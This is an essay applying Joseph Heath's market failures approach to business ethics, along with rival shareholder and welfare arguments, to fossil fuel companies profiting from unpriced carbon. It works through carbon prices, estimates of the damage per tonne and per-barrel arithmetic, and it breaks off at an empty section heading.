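# Fossil fuel companies, unpriced carbon and the market failures approach to business ethics, with its lessons for AI developers

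## Unpriced carbon and the market failures approach

Oil, gas and coal companies sell fuels that release carbon dioxide when customers burn them. This warms the climate, and most of the losses fall on people who neither sold nor bought the fuel. The sales are lawful, and in most of the world no tax, permit or liability rule charges anyone for the damage. Business ethicists disagree about how to judge the profit. One influential theory, the market failures approach of Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, derives what a firm may do to make money from the reasons for having markets. Rival theories start from duties to shareholders, the wrong of harming people, rights, or a duty to repair damage. The dispute also applies to the companies that train the most capable AI models, if those models expose the public to catastrophic risks for which the companies pay nothing.

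### Efficiency and external costs

Heath takes his standard from welfare economics. A state of affairs is Pareto efficient when no change could make one person better off without making somebody else worse off. A change that benefits at least one person and leaves nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement. Suppose a buyer who would have paid $30 for a shirt gets it for $20 from a seller who would have accepted $12. If the sale affects nobody else, it is a Pareto improvement. Efficiency is a modest ideal. A distribution in which one person owns nearly everything can satisfy it, since any transfer would leave the owner worse off. Heath counts this modesty as an advantage. As Endörfer and Larue explain in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2022), he thinks arguments from equality always set winners against losers, whereas a gain in efficiency can in principle benefit everyone and so ought to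 be less controversial.

By the first welfare theorem, if a market is perfectly competitive and everyone in it trades to their own greatest advantage, the outcome is Pareto efficient. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved a general version in 1954. Perfect competition requires buyers and sellers with complete and consistent preferences, a market for everything they care about, no cost of making a deal, nobody powerful enough to set the price, equal information on both sides of a bargain, and no external costs. Heath calls these the Pareto conditions. When one of them fails and the market outcome is inefficient, economists call this a market failure.

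A negative externality is a cost that a transaction imposes on third parties and that its price does not reflect. Not every loss to an outsider counts. Endörfer and Larue imagine a grower of red apples who loses her living because blue apples come into fashion. Economists call her loss a pecuniary externality because it comes through a change in prices. It is compatible with perfect competition and efficiency, though perhaps not with justice. Pollution does count, because no price reflects the harm to the people who breathe it, and so does climate damage. In a 2012 explainer republished by the Grantham Research Institute at LSE, the economists Alex Bowen, Simon Dietz and Naomi Hicks note that most of the effects of emissions fall on future generations or on people in developing countries, so emitters have at most an ethical reason to hold back and the market produces too much greenhouse gas.

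An example with invented figures shows what "too much" means. Suppose a company spends $190 to extract and deliver fuel that will emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, which will do $100 of damage to other people. The company sells the fuel for $200 to a customer who values it at $250. The customer gains $50 and the company $10, while third parties lose $100. The third parties could have offered the customer and the company a total of $80 to call off the sale, and everyone would have been better off. Nobody makes such an offer, because the victims live all over the world and many have not been born yet.

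A Pigouvian tax, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the external damage, which here is $100. If the tax raises the price of the fuel to $300, the customer who valued it at $250 stops buying. Another customer, who values the same fuel at $400, still buys it and is $100 better off. That customer's tonne goes into the atmosphere, but this is efficient because the fuel benefits its user more than it harms other people. A ban would eliminate that net benefit. In *Fossil Fuels*, the philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo (2022) concludes more generally that the right carbon price would lead to the socially optimal level of fuel use, which need not be zero. He adds that a trading scheme, in which a government caps total emissions and emitters buy and sell allowances, is in most cases equivalent to a tax if the government has enough information.

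The $100 tax goes to the treasury, and unless the government passes it on to the third parties, they bear the loss as before. The company still earns its $10 from the customer who valued the fuel at $400, but it loses the $10 from the other customer, which it could earn only while the damage was unpriced.

### The argument from efficiency to duty

Heath named the theory in a 2004 essay, "A Market Failures Approach to Business Ethics", and developed it in books published in 2014 and 2023. Endörfer and Larue call it one of the most prominent theories of business ethics in recent years, and cite a 2011 article by the philosopher Wayne Norman for its growing influence. The legal scholar Rauterberg (2016) describes it as an alternative to the two standard views. Shareholder theorists hold that managers should pursue the owners' returns within the law, while stakeholder theorists want them to balance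 the interests of everyone the firm affects, from employees and suppliers to the wider society. Heath accepts much of the shareholder view but objects to how its defenders apply it.

Heath argues in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) that much of everyday morality prevents people from pursuing their own advantage in ways that leave all of them worse off. His example is the rule against dropping newspapers in a subway car. Each rider would rather leave the paper behind, but every rider prefers a clean car. Two petrol stations on the same street are in a similar position, since both would earn more if neither cut its price. Yet hardly anyone wants their owners to stop undercutting each other, and antitrust law forbids them to agree to do so.

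Market competition benefits people outside the contest. When sellers undercut each other and buyers bid against each other, prices move towards the level at which supply meets demand, so more mutually beneficial exchanges take place. The resulting prices also show everyone else in the economy what is scarce. These benefits justify the market as an institution, and they explain why a manager may drive a hard bargain or take a rival's customers without considering the rival's feelings. The manager need not intend to benefit the public, so long as the firm's strategies are consistent with the benefits that justify the market.

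Heath holds that competition exempts competitors from particular moral duties but not from the rest of morality. If profit-seeking is acceptable because it makes the economy more efficient, that justification does not cover a firm that profits by undermining the conditions on which efficiency depends. Heath quotes Arrow, one of the two economists behind the 1954 proof, who wrote in 1973 that the classical efficiency arguments for profit maximisation "do not apply" when those conditions fail. The central rule of the market failures approach is therefore that firms should not exploit market failure.

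Heath illustrates the difference with a case from Hungary. In 1994, shortly after the country privatised food production, doctors traced an epidemic of lead poisoning to paprika. Producers had been grinding old paint into the spice to improve its colour. They were competing for customers, as producers should, but by a method the customers could not see, and each firm that adulterated its paprika put pressure on the others to do the same. On Heath's analysis, polluters gain their advantage in a similar way. A firm that can push a cost onto outsiders charges a price that is "too low" relative to what its product costs society. It looks more productive than it is, and the economy puts too many resources into what it makes. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), Heath objects to the exploitation of such imperfections, not to the profit motive itself. His benchmark is a company that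 has "fully internalized all costs" and charges its customers accordingly.

Heath argues that law is too blunt an instrument to do all this alone. Legislators may not have addressed a problem yet, or a rule against it may be too expensive to enforce. A food company can print "now fat free" on a product that never contained fat, and a regulator would struggle to write a rule that excludes every trick of this kind. Heath concludes that firms have beyond-compliance duties, which are moral duties that go further than the law requires. Besides the central rule, he asks managers to obey regulations even when a fine would be cheaper than compliance, to respect the purpose of a rule as well as its wording, and to keep to these standards when rivals do not. He adds that firms should not oppose rule changes meant to correct a market failure, and cites the petroleum industry's fight against the ban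 on leaded petrol as a violation.

Heath concedes that these rules are so demanding that competitive pressure would probably stop any corporation from following all of them in the near term. More fundamentally, he also concedes the theorem of the second best, according to which, once one Pareto condition has failed somewhere in the economy, satisfying more of the others need not bring the economy closer to efficiency. Heath uses the theorem against writers who think that an approximately competitive market makes morality unnecessary. It also threatens his own position, because some condition always fails, and a manager who avoids exploiting one failure has no guarantee that the whole economy will become more efficient. Endörfer and Larue make the related argument that, to act as if markets were perfectly competitive, managers would need information that only people in perfectly competitive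 markets have.

These are serious objections to a general theory of business conduct, but they are a weaker defense of selling unpriced carbon. Emitters clearly pay less than the damage they do, and a well-known remedy exists. *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) cites a University of Chicago survey of about 40 prominent economists, almost all of whom agree that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than other policies. Endörfer and Larue would replace Heath's rule with a narrower one, under which firms must not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant, morally relevant harm. Climate damage is a strong candidate for such harm, too.

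### The producers and the price of carbon

In 2013 Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute published a database that traced emissions to the firms and states that had produced the fuel or cement. Using production records going back to 1854, he attributed 63% of estimated historical emissions up to 2010 to 90 producers, which he called carbon majors. InfluenceMap, a research organisation, now maintains the database. Researchers multiply the amounts of oil, gas and coal that each company reports having produced by the carbon that each fuel releases when burned. They then add estimates of the company's operational emissions, such as leaking methane and flared gas. Nearly 90% of the total comes from customers burning the fuel that the companies sold.

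The latest edition, InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, covers 166 active producers, whose output led to 34.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2024. They account for 80% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement, and 32 companies account for more than half. The table below, drawn from the update, shows shares of the same world total, and its cumulative column covers emissions since 1750.

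| Company | Ownership | Share in 2024 | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | state | 4.28% | 3.66% |
| Coal India | state | 3.92% | 1.71% |
| Gazprom | state | 2.76% | 2.33% |
| ExxonMobil | investors | 1.58% | 2.79% |
| Chevron | investors | 1.33% | 3.08% |
| Shell | investors | 0.97% | 2.02% |

The well-known Western oil companies account for a larger share of historical emissions than of current ones. In 2024, fuel and cement from investor-owned companies were responsible for 23.7% of emissions, while those from state-owned companies were responsible for more than half. Heath wrote for managers who compete in markets on behalf of private owners, so his theory fits ExxonMobil more easily than a national oil company that also carries out its government's policy. Tracing a tonne of emissions to a producer also does not settle who is to blame for it. Another researcher could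 assign the same tonne to the driver who burned the petrol, or to the country where the driver lives, without contradicting Heede.

Most of the world's greenhouse gas emissions carry no direct carbon price. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), governments now run 87 carbon taxes and trading schemes, which cover just over 29% of emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. Coverage is growing slowly, and the price has doubled in a decade. The schemes raised more than $107 billion in 2025, or about $2 for each of the 53.2 billion tonnes the world emitted in 2024. That figure understates what some emitters pay for each additional tonne, because many trading schemes give away part of their allowances. But revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20% in 2025, largely because Canada had ended its federal fuel charge, according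 to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* (2026).

Most emitters pay less for their carbon than the averages suggest. Ritchie and Rosado, who count only carbon dioxide, find that 71% of emissions carry no price and less than 10% are priced above $10 a tonne. Less than half a percent are priced above $100, and median estimates of the damage per tonne tend to be higher than that. They also calculate that a carbon price of $10 adds about 2% to the cost of petrol, too little for drivers to notice amid ordinary changes in oil prices, while $100 adds around 15%.

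Regulation can partly substitute for a carbon price. A power plant that must capture its carbon bears a cost for it even though it pays no tax, and Mintz-Woo observes that almost every fossil fuel policy creates an implicit carbon price in this way. The United States has no federal carbon tax or trading scheme, so federal climate policy has relied on such rules, and in 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began removing them. In February it revoked the endangerment finding, its 2009 determination that six greenhouse gases endanger human health, and repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump repeals EPA's ability to regulate climate pollution*, explains that the finding had been the basis for federal limits on vehicles, power plants and the oil and gas industry. On 14 September EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most greenhouse gas requirements for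 power plants, put the savings at $310 billion, and proposed to rescind the rest. Savings for power companies are a gain in efficiency only if they exceed the damage from the additional emissions.

The law is still unsettled. The power plant repeal takes effect on 16 November 2026, but some standards for new plants remain until the agency completes its wider proposal (The National Law Review, *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules*, 2026). Opponents have challenged the February decision in court, and on 5 October a federal appeals panel refused to suspend it while one group of challengers pursues its case (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026). Liability could also put a price on the damage. The Supreme Court scheduled argument for 5 October in a suit by Boulder County, Colorado, against the oil company Suncor, which *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution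 Standards* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes as a dispute over liability under state tort law.

While carbon is unpriced, a fossil fuel company can obey every law, charge no more than the market price, and still earn part of its income from sales that would not happen if somebody had to pay for the damage. In the invented example, that part was the $10 from the customer who valued the fuel at $250. No real company's accounts list it separately. Although the customer wanted the fuel and the government chose not to tax it, Heath's argument implies that the case for markets does not entitle the company to a profit that exists only because the damage is unpriced. Defenders of lawful profit deny this.

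## Arguments that a lawful profit is enough

An oil company that obeys the law can defend its profit as follows:

1. Shareholders own the company, and its managers work for them.
2. A manager who gives up lawful profit for a public cause therefore spends other people's money.
3. Society does better when managers pursue profit than when they pursue any other goal.
4. When profit-seeking harms outsiders, an elected government should decide how much harm to allow and what to charge for it.
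5. Governments allow the sale of fossil fuels, and most of them charge little or nothing for the damage.

If all these claims are true, it is hard to see whom the company wrongs by selling fuel at the market price. Defenders often present the claims together, but an appeal to owners' rights needs quite different support from an appeal to general welfare or to democracy.

### What managers owe the owners

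The best-known defense of shareholder theory is the economist Milton Friedman's newspaper essay *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). It starts from the fact that an executive is an employee. The owners hire him to run the business as they wish, and they generally wish to make as much money as possible while keeping to the law and to "ethical custom". If he spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's own interest justifies, he lowers the owners' returns, raises prices or cuts wages. The shareholders, customers and workers could have spent that money on the environment themselves if they had wanted to. Friedman does not object when a sole proprietor makes the same choice, because the money is his own, or when an executive gives away part of his salary or refuses to work for a particular company.

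This is a good argument against corporate charity, but Friedman also applies it to pollution. He lists cutting pollution beside holding down prices to fight inflation and hiring the long-term unemployed, as if all three were contributions to good causes. Hiring an unemployed worker helps him, whereas cutting pollution reduces the harm a company does to others. Philosophers call the duty to help others a positive duty and the duty not to harm them a negative duty, and many regard the negative duty as stricter. *Why Business Firms Have Moral Obligations to Mitigate Climate Change* (Schwenkenbecher, 2018) argues that a firm's duty to cut emissions is a negative one, even though its emissions do harm only in combination with everyone else's.

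If Schwenkenbecher is right, shareholders cannot complain that the manager has given away their money, because an owner cannot authorise an agent to do what the owner has no right to do. For example, a landlord who may not empty his septic tank into the neighbour's garden may not hire somebody to do it either. Schwenkenbecher calls the duty pro tanto, meaning that weightier duties can override it, and she allows that the duty to shareholders may sometimes be one of them.

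In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) agree with Friedman that managers of many public companies should serve the shareholders, but they deny that shareholders care only about money. Someone who would spend $100 of her own to prevent $120 of pollution presumably wants her company to do so too. Friedman could reply that she should spend her dividend on the environment. Hart and Zingales answer that this works only if she can undo what the company did, and no shareholder has the means to reverse an oil project.

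They build a simple model of the choice. Suppose that a dirty project earns $100 million and does $50 million of damage to outsiders, while a clean project earns $80 million and does none. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight λ between 0, for someone who does not care about outsiders, and 1, for someone who counts their losses in full. She votes for the clean project if

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage,

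which here is 20/50, or 0.4. Now suppose instead that the company gives up $20 million to prevent only $20 million of damage. The threshold rises to 1, so nobody votes for the clean project. Hart and Zingales treat this as the case of corporate charity, in which Friedman was right.

A shareholder vote would answer Friedman's complaint that managers spend money without the owners' consent. But it would protect outsiders only as far as the owners care about them. If most shareholders gave outsiders a weight of 0.3, the dirty project would go ahead. Hart and Zingales explain what managers may do for shareholders, but they leave open what a company owes to the people it harms.

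Friedman also denies that a company can have moral obligations, because "only people can have responsibilities". Schwenkenbecher replies with the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency. They argue that an organisation can be an agent if it has formal or informal rules that turn its members' views into group judgments, and if it acts on those judgments in a reliably rational way. It can also bear responsibility if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and obtain the evidence it needs to judge the options, and controls which option it takes. The requirement that it understand is the controversial one, because a company has no mind. List and Pettit answer that its members have minds, and that nothing in principle prevents them from putting a moral question on the agenda. An oil company's directors, for example, can discuss whether a new field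 would do too much damage and vote against it.

Hormio (2017), in *Can Corporations Have (Moral) Responsibility Regarding Climate Change Mitigation?*, treats corporate moral responsibility as real without trying to settle whether companies can have it, and points to other philosophers who think the question of agency can be left aside. They are probably right about the oil case, because even if companies cannot have responsibilities, the directors who approve a project and the owners who profit from it can. Friedman would say that a director's responsibilities at work are to the owners, but then the question is again what owners may ask of their agents.

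### Profit-seeking and general welfare

A defender of lawful profit can argue from results instead of ownership. Jensen (2002), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, recommends "enlightened value maximization". On this view, managers should pay attention to employees, customers and other stakeholders, but when their interests conflict, they should choose whatever makes the firm most valuable in the long run.

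The philosopher Brian Berkey counts Jensen among the defenders of what he calls the Social Welfare Argument. According to this argument, universal profit-seeking would maximise welfare under perfect competition, and real markets come close enough to this ideal that no other rule for managers would do better. In *Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Social Welfare*, Jones and Felps (2013) assessed the steps of this argument by a utilitarian standard and found only a weak link between shareholders' wealth and general welfare.

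Berkey's *But What if Maximizing Profits Destroys the Planet?* contrasts this with reasoning like Friedman's, which he calls the Property Rights Argument. He argues that the two support incompatible principles, though people often treat them as complementary. Rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of good results, so if shareholders have a right to the highest return, managers owe it to them even when everyone knows that society will be worse off. But if welfare is what matters, shareholders have no right that takes priority over it.

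A defender might try to reconcile the Social Welfare Argument with the Property Rights Argument by claiming that society should give shareholders strong property rights because doing so makes people better off. Berkey replies that the two arguments would still require managers to maximise different things. The first concerns the firm's profits over an indefinite future, while the second concerns the returns of present shareholders for as long as they hold their shares, since future shareholders do not own anything yet.

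He illustrates this with a house. The owner plans to live there for about ten years and then sell, and hires an agent to manage the building so that the sale price exceeds the money spent on it by as much as possible. In the year before the sale, the agent finds that he has to replace the plumbing and the insulation. He can buy good pipes, or cheaper ones that will probably force later owners to pay for expensive repairs. Inspectors cannot tell them apart for a while after installation. He can also buy safe insulation, or a cheaper kind that is legal but that many experts believe causes cancer. Few buyers know about the danger, and most inspectors would not notice it. An agent who owes the owner the highest return buys the cheap pipes and insulation, while one who has to maximise the long-term value of the house buys the better ones at the present owner's expense.

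Berkey thinks that managers often face choices of this kind, and that the two principles agree only by coincidence. That is probably too strong for companies listed on a stock exchange. The agent's trick depends on buyers who cannot see what they are buying. If they could see the pipes, a house with bad ones would sell for less, and the owner would have a reason to install good ones. Shareholders also sell to buyers who try to estimate later profits, so a plan that ruins the company in 20 years can lower the share price today. The two principles diverge most when managers can hide the long-term costs.

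Berkey's conclusion about the climate does not depend on how often this happens, because he argues that both principles lead oil companies to keep extracting. Present shareholders gain most if a company takes as much profit as possible from its reserves over the next few decades. The large producers have expertise, infrastructure and political connections in fossil fuels that they lack in clean energy. Berkey cites an International Energy Agency finding that the oil and gas industry supplied 1% of the world's investment in clean energy in 2023. That share is small, but it does not show whether the industry was unable or unwilling to invest more. Cheap fossil fuel also affects companies outside the industry, most of which have to use the cheapest energy to maximise their shareholders' returns.

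Berkey argues that the long-run principle does not favour restraint for a company that cannot survive an energy transition, although one might expect a company that looks 50 years ahead to worry about a hotter world. Suppose, with invented figures, that an oil company can earn $5 billion a year from its fields for 25 years and then close. It could instead stop after ten years and spend $20 billion on a wind business, but its rivals are so far ahead that the business would bring in only $15 billion over its whole life. The company would give up $75 billion of oil profit and lose another $5 billion on wind. It has no profitable future to protect, so it maximises even its long-run profit by extracting now and going out of business later.

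Companies that would survive the transition face a collective action problem. As a group, they would earn more if warming stayed low. One study that Berkey cites estimates that 2°C of warming would cause $8.1 trillion to $11.6 trillion more economic damage by 2050 than 1.5°C would. But the warming caused by any one company's emissions has almost no effect on that company's future profits, so even a small gain from emitting outweighs it. Each manager who follows the long-run principle therefore keeps emitting, and nearly all the companies end up poorer than if they had all limited their emissions.

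A carbon tax would change these incentives, and a defender of profit-seeking can fairly say that managers would then cut emissions for the sake of profit. Berkey replies that companies with no future in clean energy maximise their profit by opposing the tax, and that some are rich enough that they might block it. In that case, every manager could do what the principle requires and severe warming would still follow. Berkey claims only that this could happen, and the possibility would matter less in a country where the industry had little influence. But it shows that the Social Welfare Argument cannot rely on a carbon tax if it also implies that some managers should try to prevent one.

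The welfare argument is still a good reason to let managers pursue profit where prices reflect most of the costs, but not where carbon is unpriced. Berkey does not claim to have a replacement, and he doubts that the prominent rival theories in business ethics deal with climate change any better.

### Companies and governments

A more careful defender admits that profit-seeking can do harm but says the government should deal with it. Gatti, Gomtsian and Romano (2024), in *Corporate Governance for Carbon Majors*, identify two assumptions behind this division of labour. Mutualism is the idea that a company can enrich its shareholders only by creating value for the other people it affects, since workers, lenders and customers can refuse a bad contract or go to court. Separability is the idea that companies can concentrate on making money because governments and individuals can prevent or repair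 the damage.

Gatti and colleagues argue that both assumptions fail for carbon majors. Future generations can neither bargain with an oil company nor sue it, so a company that saves money by not reducing its emissions moves wealth from future generations to its present shareholders. Lawsuits cannot fix this because the victims are so dispersed, particular losses are difficult to trace to particular polluters, and no company could pay for all the harm. They cite an estimate that climate change will cause 83 million excess deaths by 2100. Regulators know less than the companies they regulate and face heavy lobbying. Governments that tax carbon fear that industry will move to countries that do not. Studies of the European Union's trading scheme estimate that it reduces emissions by between 0% and 1.5% a year.

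The evidence on carbon pricing is weaker than the rest, because most carbon prices are so low that their small effect does not show that an adequate price would fail. Governments could do much of the job that the division of labour gives them, but have chosen not to. That choice still defeats separability in practice, because people who lose their homes to a flood are no better off if a government could have prevented it. In *On a stakeholder model of corporate governance*, even Karpoff (2021), who thinks that a stakeholder focus has limited benefits, considers externalities the most promising reason for one.

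It does not follow that managers should take over from governments, and Friedman's essay is strongest on this point. He compares an executive who spends the company's money on a social objective to an official who levies a tax and decides how to use the proceeds. Voters did not elect the executive, and no court or parliament supervises him. Knowing how to run a company does not qualify him to decide how much the public should sacrifice or what share his own customers should bear. Some reply that the problem is too urgent to wait for politics. Friedman answers that they have failed to persuade a majority and now want to get their way by undemocratic means. The recent repeals of American climate rules strengthen the objection, since an elected administration has considered federal limits on emissions and removed them.

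Much of the objection is right. Climate policy involves choices about who pays for more expensive energy, how fast poor countries should give up coal, and how much people today should sacrifice for future generations. An oil executive has no mandate to make these choices for everyone else. Estimates of the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, do not remove the need for judgment. The official carbon values that Gatti and colleagues cite range from $51 a tonne in the United States to €131 in European Commission guidance for 2023.

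But a company can restrain itself without answering them. Hormio points out that taking social interests into account is very different from deciding what they are. Permitting something is not the same as ordering it, so a company that declines to open a lawful oil field does not overrule the voters. Its managers may have to explain themselves to the shareholders, and they can seek the shareholders' consent through the kind of vote that Hart and Zingales propose. Hormio accepts that competition limits how much a company can do alone, and that states are responsible for creating a framework for cutting emissions.

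Friedman's appeal to the majority also assumes that the people harmed by emissions have a say. He describes an ideal market as one in which all cooperation is voluntary and nobody has to take part unless they benefit. A sale of petrol meets this standard for the driver and the oil company, but not for a farmer abroad who loses his crop to drought, or for people born in 2080. Friedman would leave such cases to politics, yet these people have no vote in the country that permits the sale. He objects that socially minded executives impose taxation without representation, and these people could make the same objection to emitters.

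Gatti and colleagues would give managers a legal mandate through a "climate duty", which directors would breach by approving a project whose carbon emissions cost society more than the project earns for shareholders. The directors would then owe the difference in damages. Suppose a project earns $1 billion and emits 15 million tonnes. If each tonne does $51 of harm, the total is $765 million and the directors have not breached the duty. If each tonne does $100 of harm, the total is $1.5 billion and they owe $500 million. Critics of stakeholder theories object that a manager who answers to many groups can justify almost any decision by pointing to one of them. Gatti and colleagues reply that directors under their duty would weigh only two quantities, both in money. They concede that courts would defer to directors who overestimated the profit in good faith, but think the duty would still stop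 the worst projects and make boards study the harm.

The proposal's test for a breach leaves out the benefit to customers, a flaw that they do not discuss. An efficient project can therefore breach the duty, although they say that only inefficient ones do. In the earlier example, the sale to the customer who valued the fuel at $400 was efficient despite the $100 of damage. But the company earned only $10 from it, so the sale would breach a duty that covered combustion emissions. A duty limited to operational emissions would miss most of the damage. A legislature would also have to enact the duty, and a legislature willing to do that against the industry's opposition might be able to pass a carbon tax instead.

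The division of labour also restricts companies, which its defenders tend to overlook. Hormio cites the business ethicist Norman Bowie, who thinks firms need do no more for the environment than the law requires, but must not lobby against environmental laws to keep an unfair advantage. Consumers cannot express their concern for the environment through the market when prices leave out the damage, so they have to do so through politics, where corporate lobbying interferes. A company may still tell legislators what a rule would cost. But if it helps defeat a carbon price, it can no longer defend its profit by saying that the public decided not to charge for the damage.

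## What the market failures approach asks of an oil company

In his 2007 essay, Heath uses pollution as a standard example of exploiting a market failure, but he doesn't judge the sale of fuel that emits carbon dioxide. A verdict has to come from his general rules. Endörfer and Larue quote two relevant ones from his 2014 book: firms should "minimize negative externalities", and where regulation falls short they should behave "as though market conditions were perfectly competitive".

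These rules extend easily to carbon. In a perfectly competitive economy, anyone who wanted to release a tonne of carbon dioxide would have to pay the people it harmed. An oil company that behaves as though it traded in such an economy must count climate damage among its own costs, even if no one charges it for that damage. It may then pursue profit as hard as it likes. But it still needs to know how much oil it may sell, which is unclear because "minimize" could mean several things.

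### Three readings of the rule

Taken literally, the rule requires a company to emit nothing, and an oil company could comply only by closing down. Endörfer and Larue use a polluted river to show why efficiency does not require zero emissions. A factory dumps toxic by-products into the river and harms the health of its own customers, who live downstream. Some pollution may be more efficient than a clean river if it makes the factory's products cheaper. Suppose that treating half of the waste costs $10,000 a year and prevents $80,000 of harm, while treating the other half costs $90,000 and prevents only $20,000. The factory should treat the first half and dump the rest, because treating the rest would cost $70,000 a year more than the harm it prevents. A duty to emit nothing would therefore conflict with efficiency, which is Heath's reason for the rule.

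The rule is more plausible if it asks a company to emit only what it would still emit under a carbon price equal to the damage from emissions. The company would then give up only the sales that such a price would prevent.

Managers could also ask what an ideal regulator would require. *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures* (von Kriegstein, 2016) describes this version of the approach, in which managers should behave roughly as if they were complying with rules that made market outcomes Pareto efficient. Von Kriegstein doubts that managers have a professional duty to do this, because he thinks the firm, not the competitive market, defines their role.

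If an ideal regulator would only tax each tonne at the value of its damage, a manager who imagines the regulator and one who imagines the tax will reach the same answer. But an ideal regulator would also consider the market's other failures. If a monopolist already sold too little oil at too high a price, for example, a tax equal to the full damage would reduce sales too far. A manager who tries to work out what the regulator would do may come closer to efficiency, but needs to know much more about the rest of the economy, so the carbon price is the more usable standard for an ordinary decision about an oil field.

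### The arithmetic of a barrel

Suppose that a barrel of oil sells for $70, costs $40 to produce and releases 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide when customers burn it. If each tonne does s dollars of damage, the barrel covers its full cost when

70 − 40 ≥ 0.43 × s.

At $51 a tonne, the damage is about $22, so the barrel passes by $8. At $190, the damage is about $82, so it fails by $52. It breaks even at about $70 a tonne.

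The result depends even more on which emissions the company counts. Suppose that extracting and refining the barrel releases another 0.05 tonnes. If the company counts only these operational emissions, the cost at $190 a tonne is $9.50, and the barrel passes with $20.50 to spare. It would fail only if a tonne did more than $600 of damage. If the company counts both kinds of emissions, the break-even point drops to about $63 a tonne.

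This test treats the barrel as worth $70 to whoever buys it. That is right for the customer who would stop buying if the price rose at all, and who would go without if the world produced one barrel less. Other customers value the oil more, and some of those sales are worth the damage. At $190 a tonne, the barrel costs society $122 ($40 for production and $82 for damage), so sales are inefficient when the customer values the barrel at between $70 and $122.

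The company cannot tell these customers apart, but charging $122 would separate them. Heath's benchmark is a company that charges customers for all its costs, so in principle the company should charge $122, but most of its customers would then buy from rivals at $70.

A carbon tax on the whole industry would work differently, because every producer would have to raise its price. If customers ended up paying $125 a barrel and $82 of that went to the government, producers would keep $43. A field that produces oil for $40 a barrel would stay open, while one that produces it for $60 would close. The barrel that fails today could therefore still be produced under a correct carbon price, because only customers who valued it at $125 or more would still be buying.

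The two calculations suit different decisions. A company deciding whether to pump more oil into today's market should use today's price. A company deciding whether a field would still be viable if the industry were taxed for its carbon damage should estimate the price producers would keep after that tax. Under the second calculation, companies with expensive fields have greater obligations than companies with cheap ones, if their oil releases the same amount of carbon.

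### Estimates of the damage per tonne

The $51 in the example is the American value that Gatti and colleagues cite, and newer official estimates are much higher. *Carbon Burden* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2025) uses figures that the EPA published in 2023. The agency projected population, income and emissions, estimated how much warming the emissions would cause, put a money value on the resulting losses, and discounted them to the present. Its estimates for a tonne emitted in 2024 run from $128 at a discount rate of 2.5% to $356 at 1.5%. The paper's baseline is $204, which assumes a rate of 2%.

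They cite a survey of over 200 economists who specialise in discounting, 77% of whom found a 2% rate acceptable. This is good support for the middle of the range, but it concerns only the discount rate, and economists also have to estimate how much harm a given amount of warming will do. The damage per tonne rises over time, from $128 in 2024 to $284 in 2080 at the highest discount rate, so a company planning a field that will produce for decades should not use today's figure throughout.

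The table applies these values to the barrel.

| Damage per tonne | Damage from burning the barrel | Left if the company counts only burning | Left if it counts only operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51 | $22 | $8 | $27 |
| $128 | $55 | −$25 | $24 |
| $204 | $88 | −$58 | $20 |
| $356 | $153 | −$123 | $12 |

The barrel fails at all three EPA values for the social cost of carbon if the company counts emissions from burning the oil, but passes at all three if it counts only emissions from its own operations. Whether the company is responsible for combustion therefore matters more here than which value is right.

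### Whose externality is combustion?

An oil company can say that it sells fuel and other people burn it. Heath describes polluters as firms that externalise their costs of production, which gives this defense some support because exhaust fumes are not a cost of producing petrol. Pástor and colleagues find it difficult to say how much responsibility for burning petrol lies with oil companies and carmakers, and how much with households. In a summary of their work, the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, calls it simplistic to hold even power companies fully accountable for their direct emissions, because demand from other industries also drives those emissions.

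An externality is a cost of a transaction, and the oil company is a party to the sale. Whether the sale is efficient does not depend on which party releases the gas. A tax would also prevent the same sales whether the petrol station or the driver had to pay it, because the price would adjust. Efficiency therefore gives neither the company nor the customer a reason to treat combustion as purely the other's problem.

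Facts about the product also count against the company. People buy petrol to burn it, and the producer can calculate from its carbon content how much carbon dioxide it will release. By contrast, a manufacturer of kitchen knives need not answer for stabbings, because they are rare and it did not sell the knives for that purpose. A producer could reasonably leave out oil that ends up in asphalt, since that oil is not burned.

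A better objection is that many companies could count the same tonne of carbon dioxide. A lorry's emissions might appear in the accounts of the oil producer, the refiner, the lorry's manufacturer, the haulage firm and the supermarket that receives the goods. Efficiency requires only that somebody in the chain bear the cost once. If the producer, the refiner and the haulage firm each charged themselves $82 a barrel, the charges would total $246 for $82 of damage, and some worthwhile deliveries would not take place.

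The company should therefore charge itself for the damage that nobody else in the chain pays for. If a tonne does $190 of damage and customers pay a carbon tax of $60, the remaining $130 comes to about $56 a barrel. Where customers pay no carbon tax, the company should charge itself the full $82 a barrel.

Customers have duties too. Endörfer and Larue point out that Heath's rules cannot apply to managers alone, because the market would remain inefficient if everyone else exploited its failures. But a small number of carbon majors produce most of the fuel, while there are hundreds of millions of drivers, few of whom know what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs. Heath also notes that managers are usually best placed to see whether a strategy lowers costs or moves them onto other people. These are practical reasons to begin with the producers, and an approach based on efficiency should take them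 seriously, because ignorance and the difficulty of bargaining are part of why the damage has no price.

An oil company has a duty to reduce its operational emissions regardless of who is responsible for the emissions from burning its fuel. If it can repair a leaking pipe for $60 per tonne of emissions avoided, and each tonne does $204 of damage, it should make the repair.

### The size of the unpaid cost

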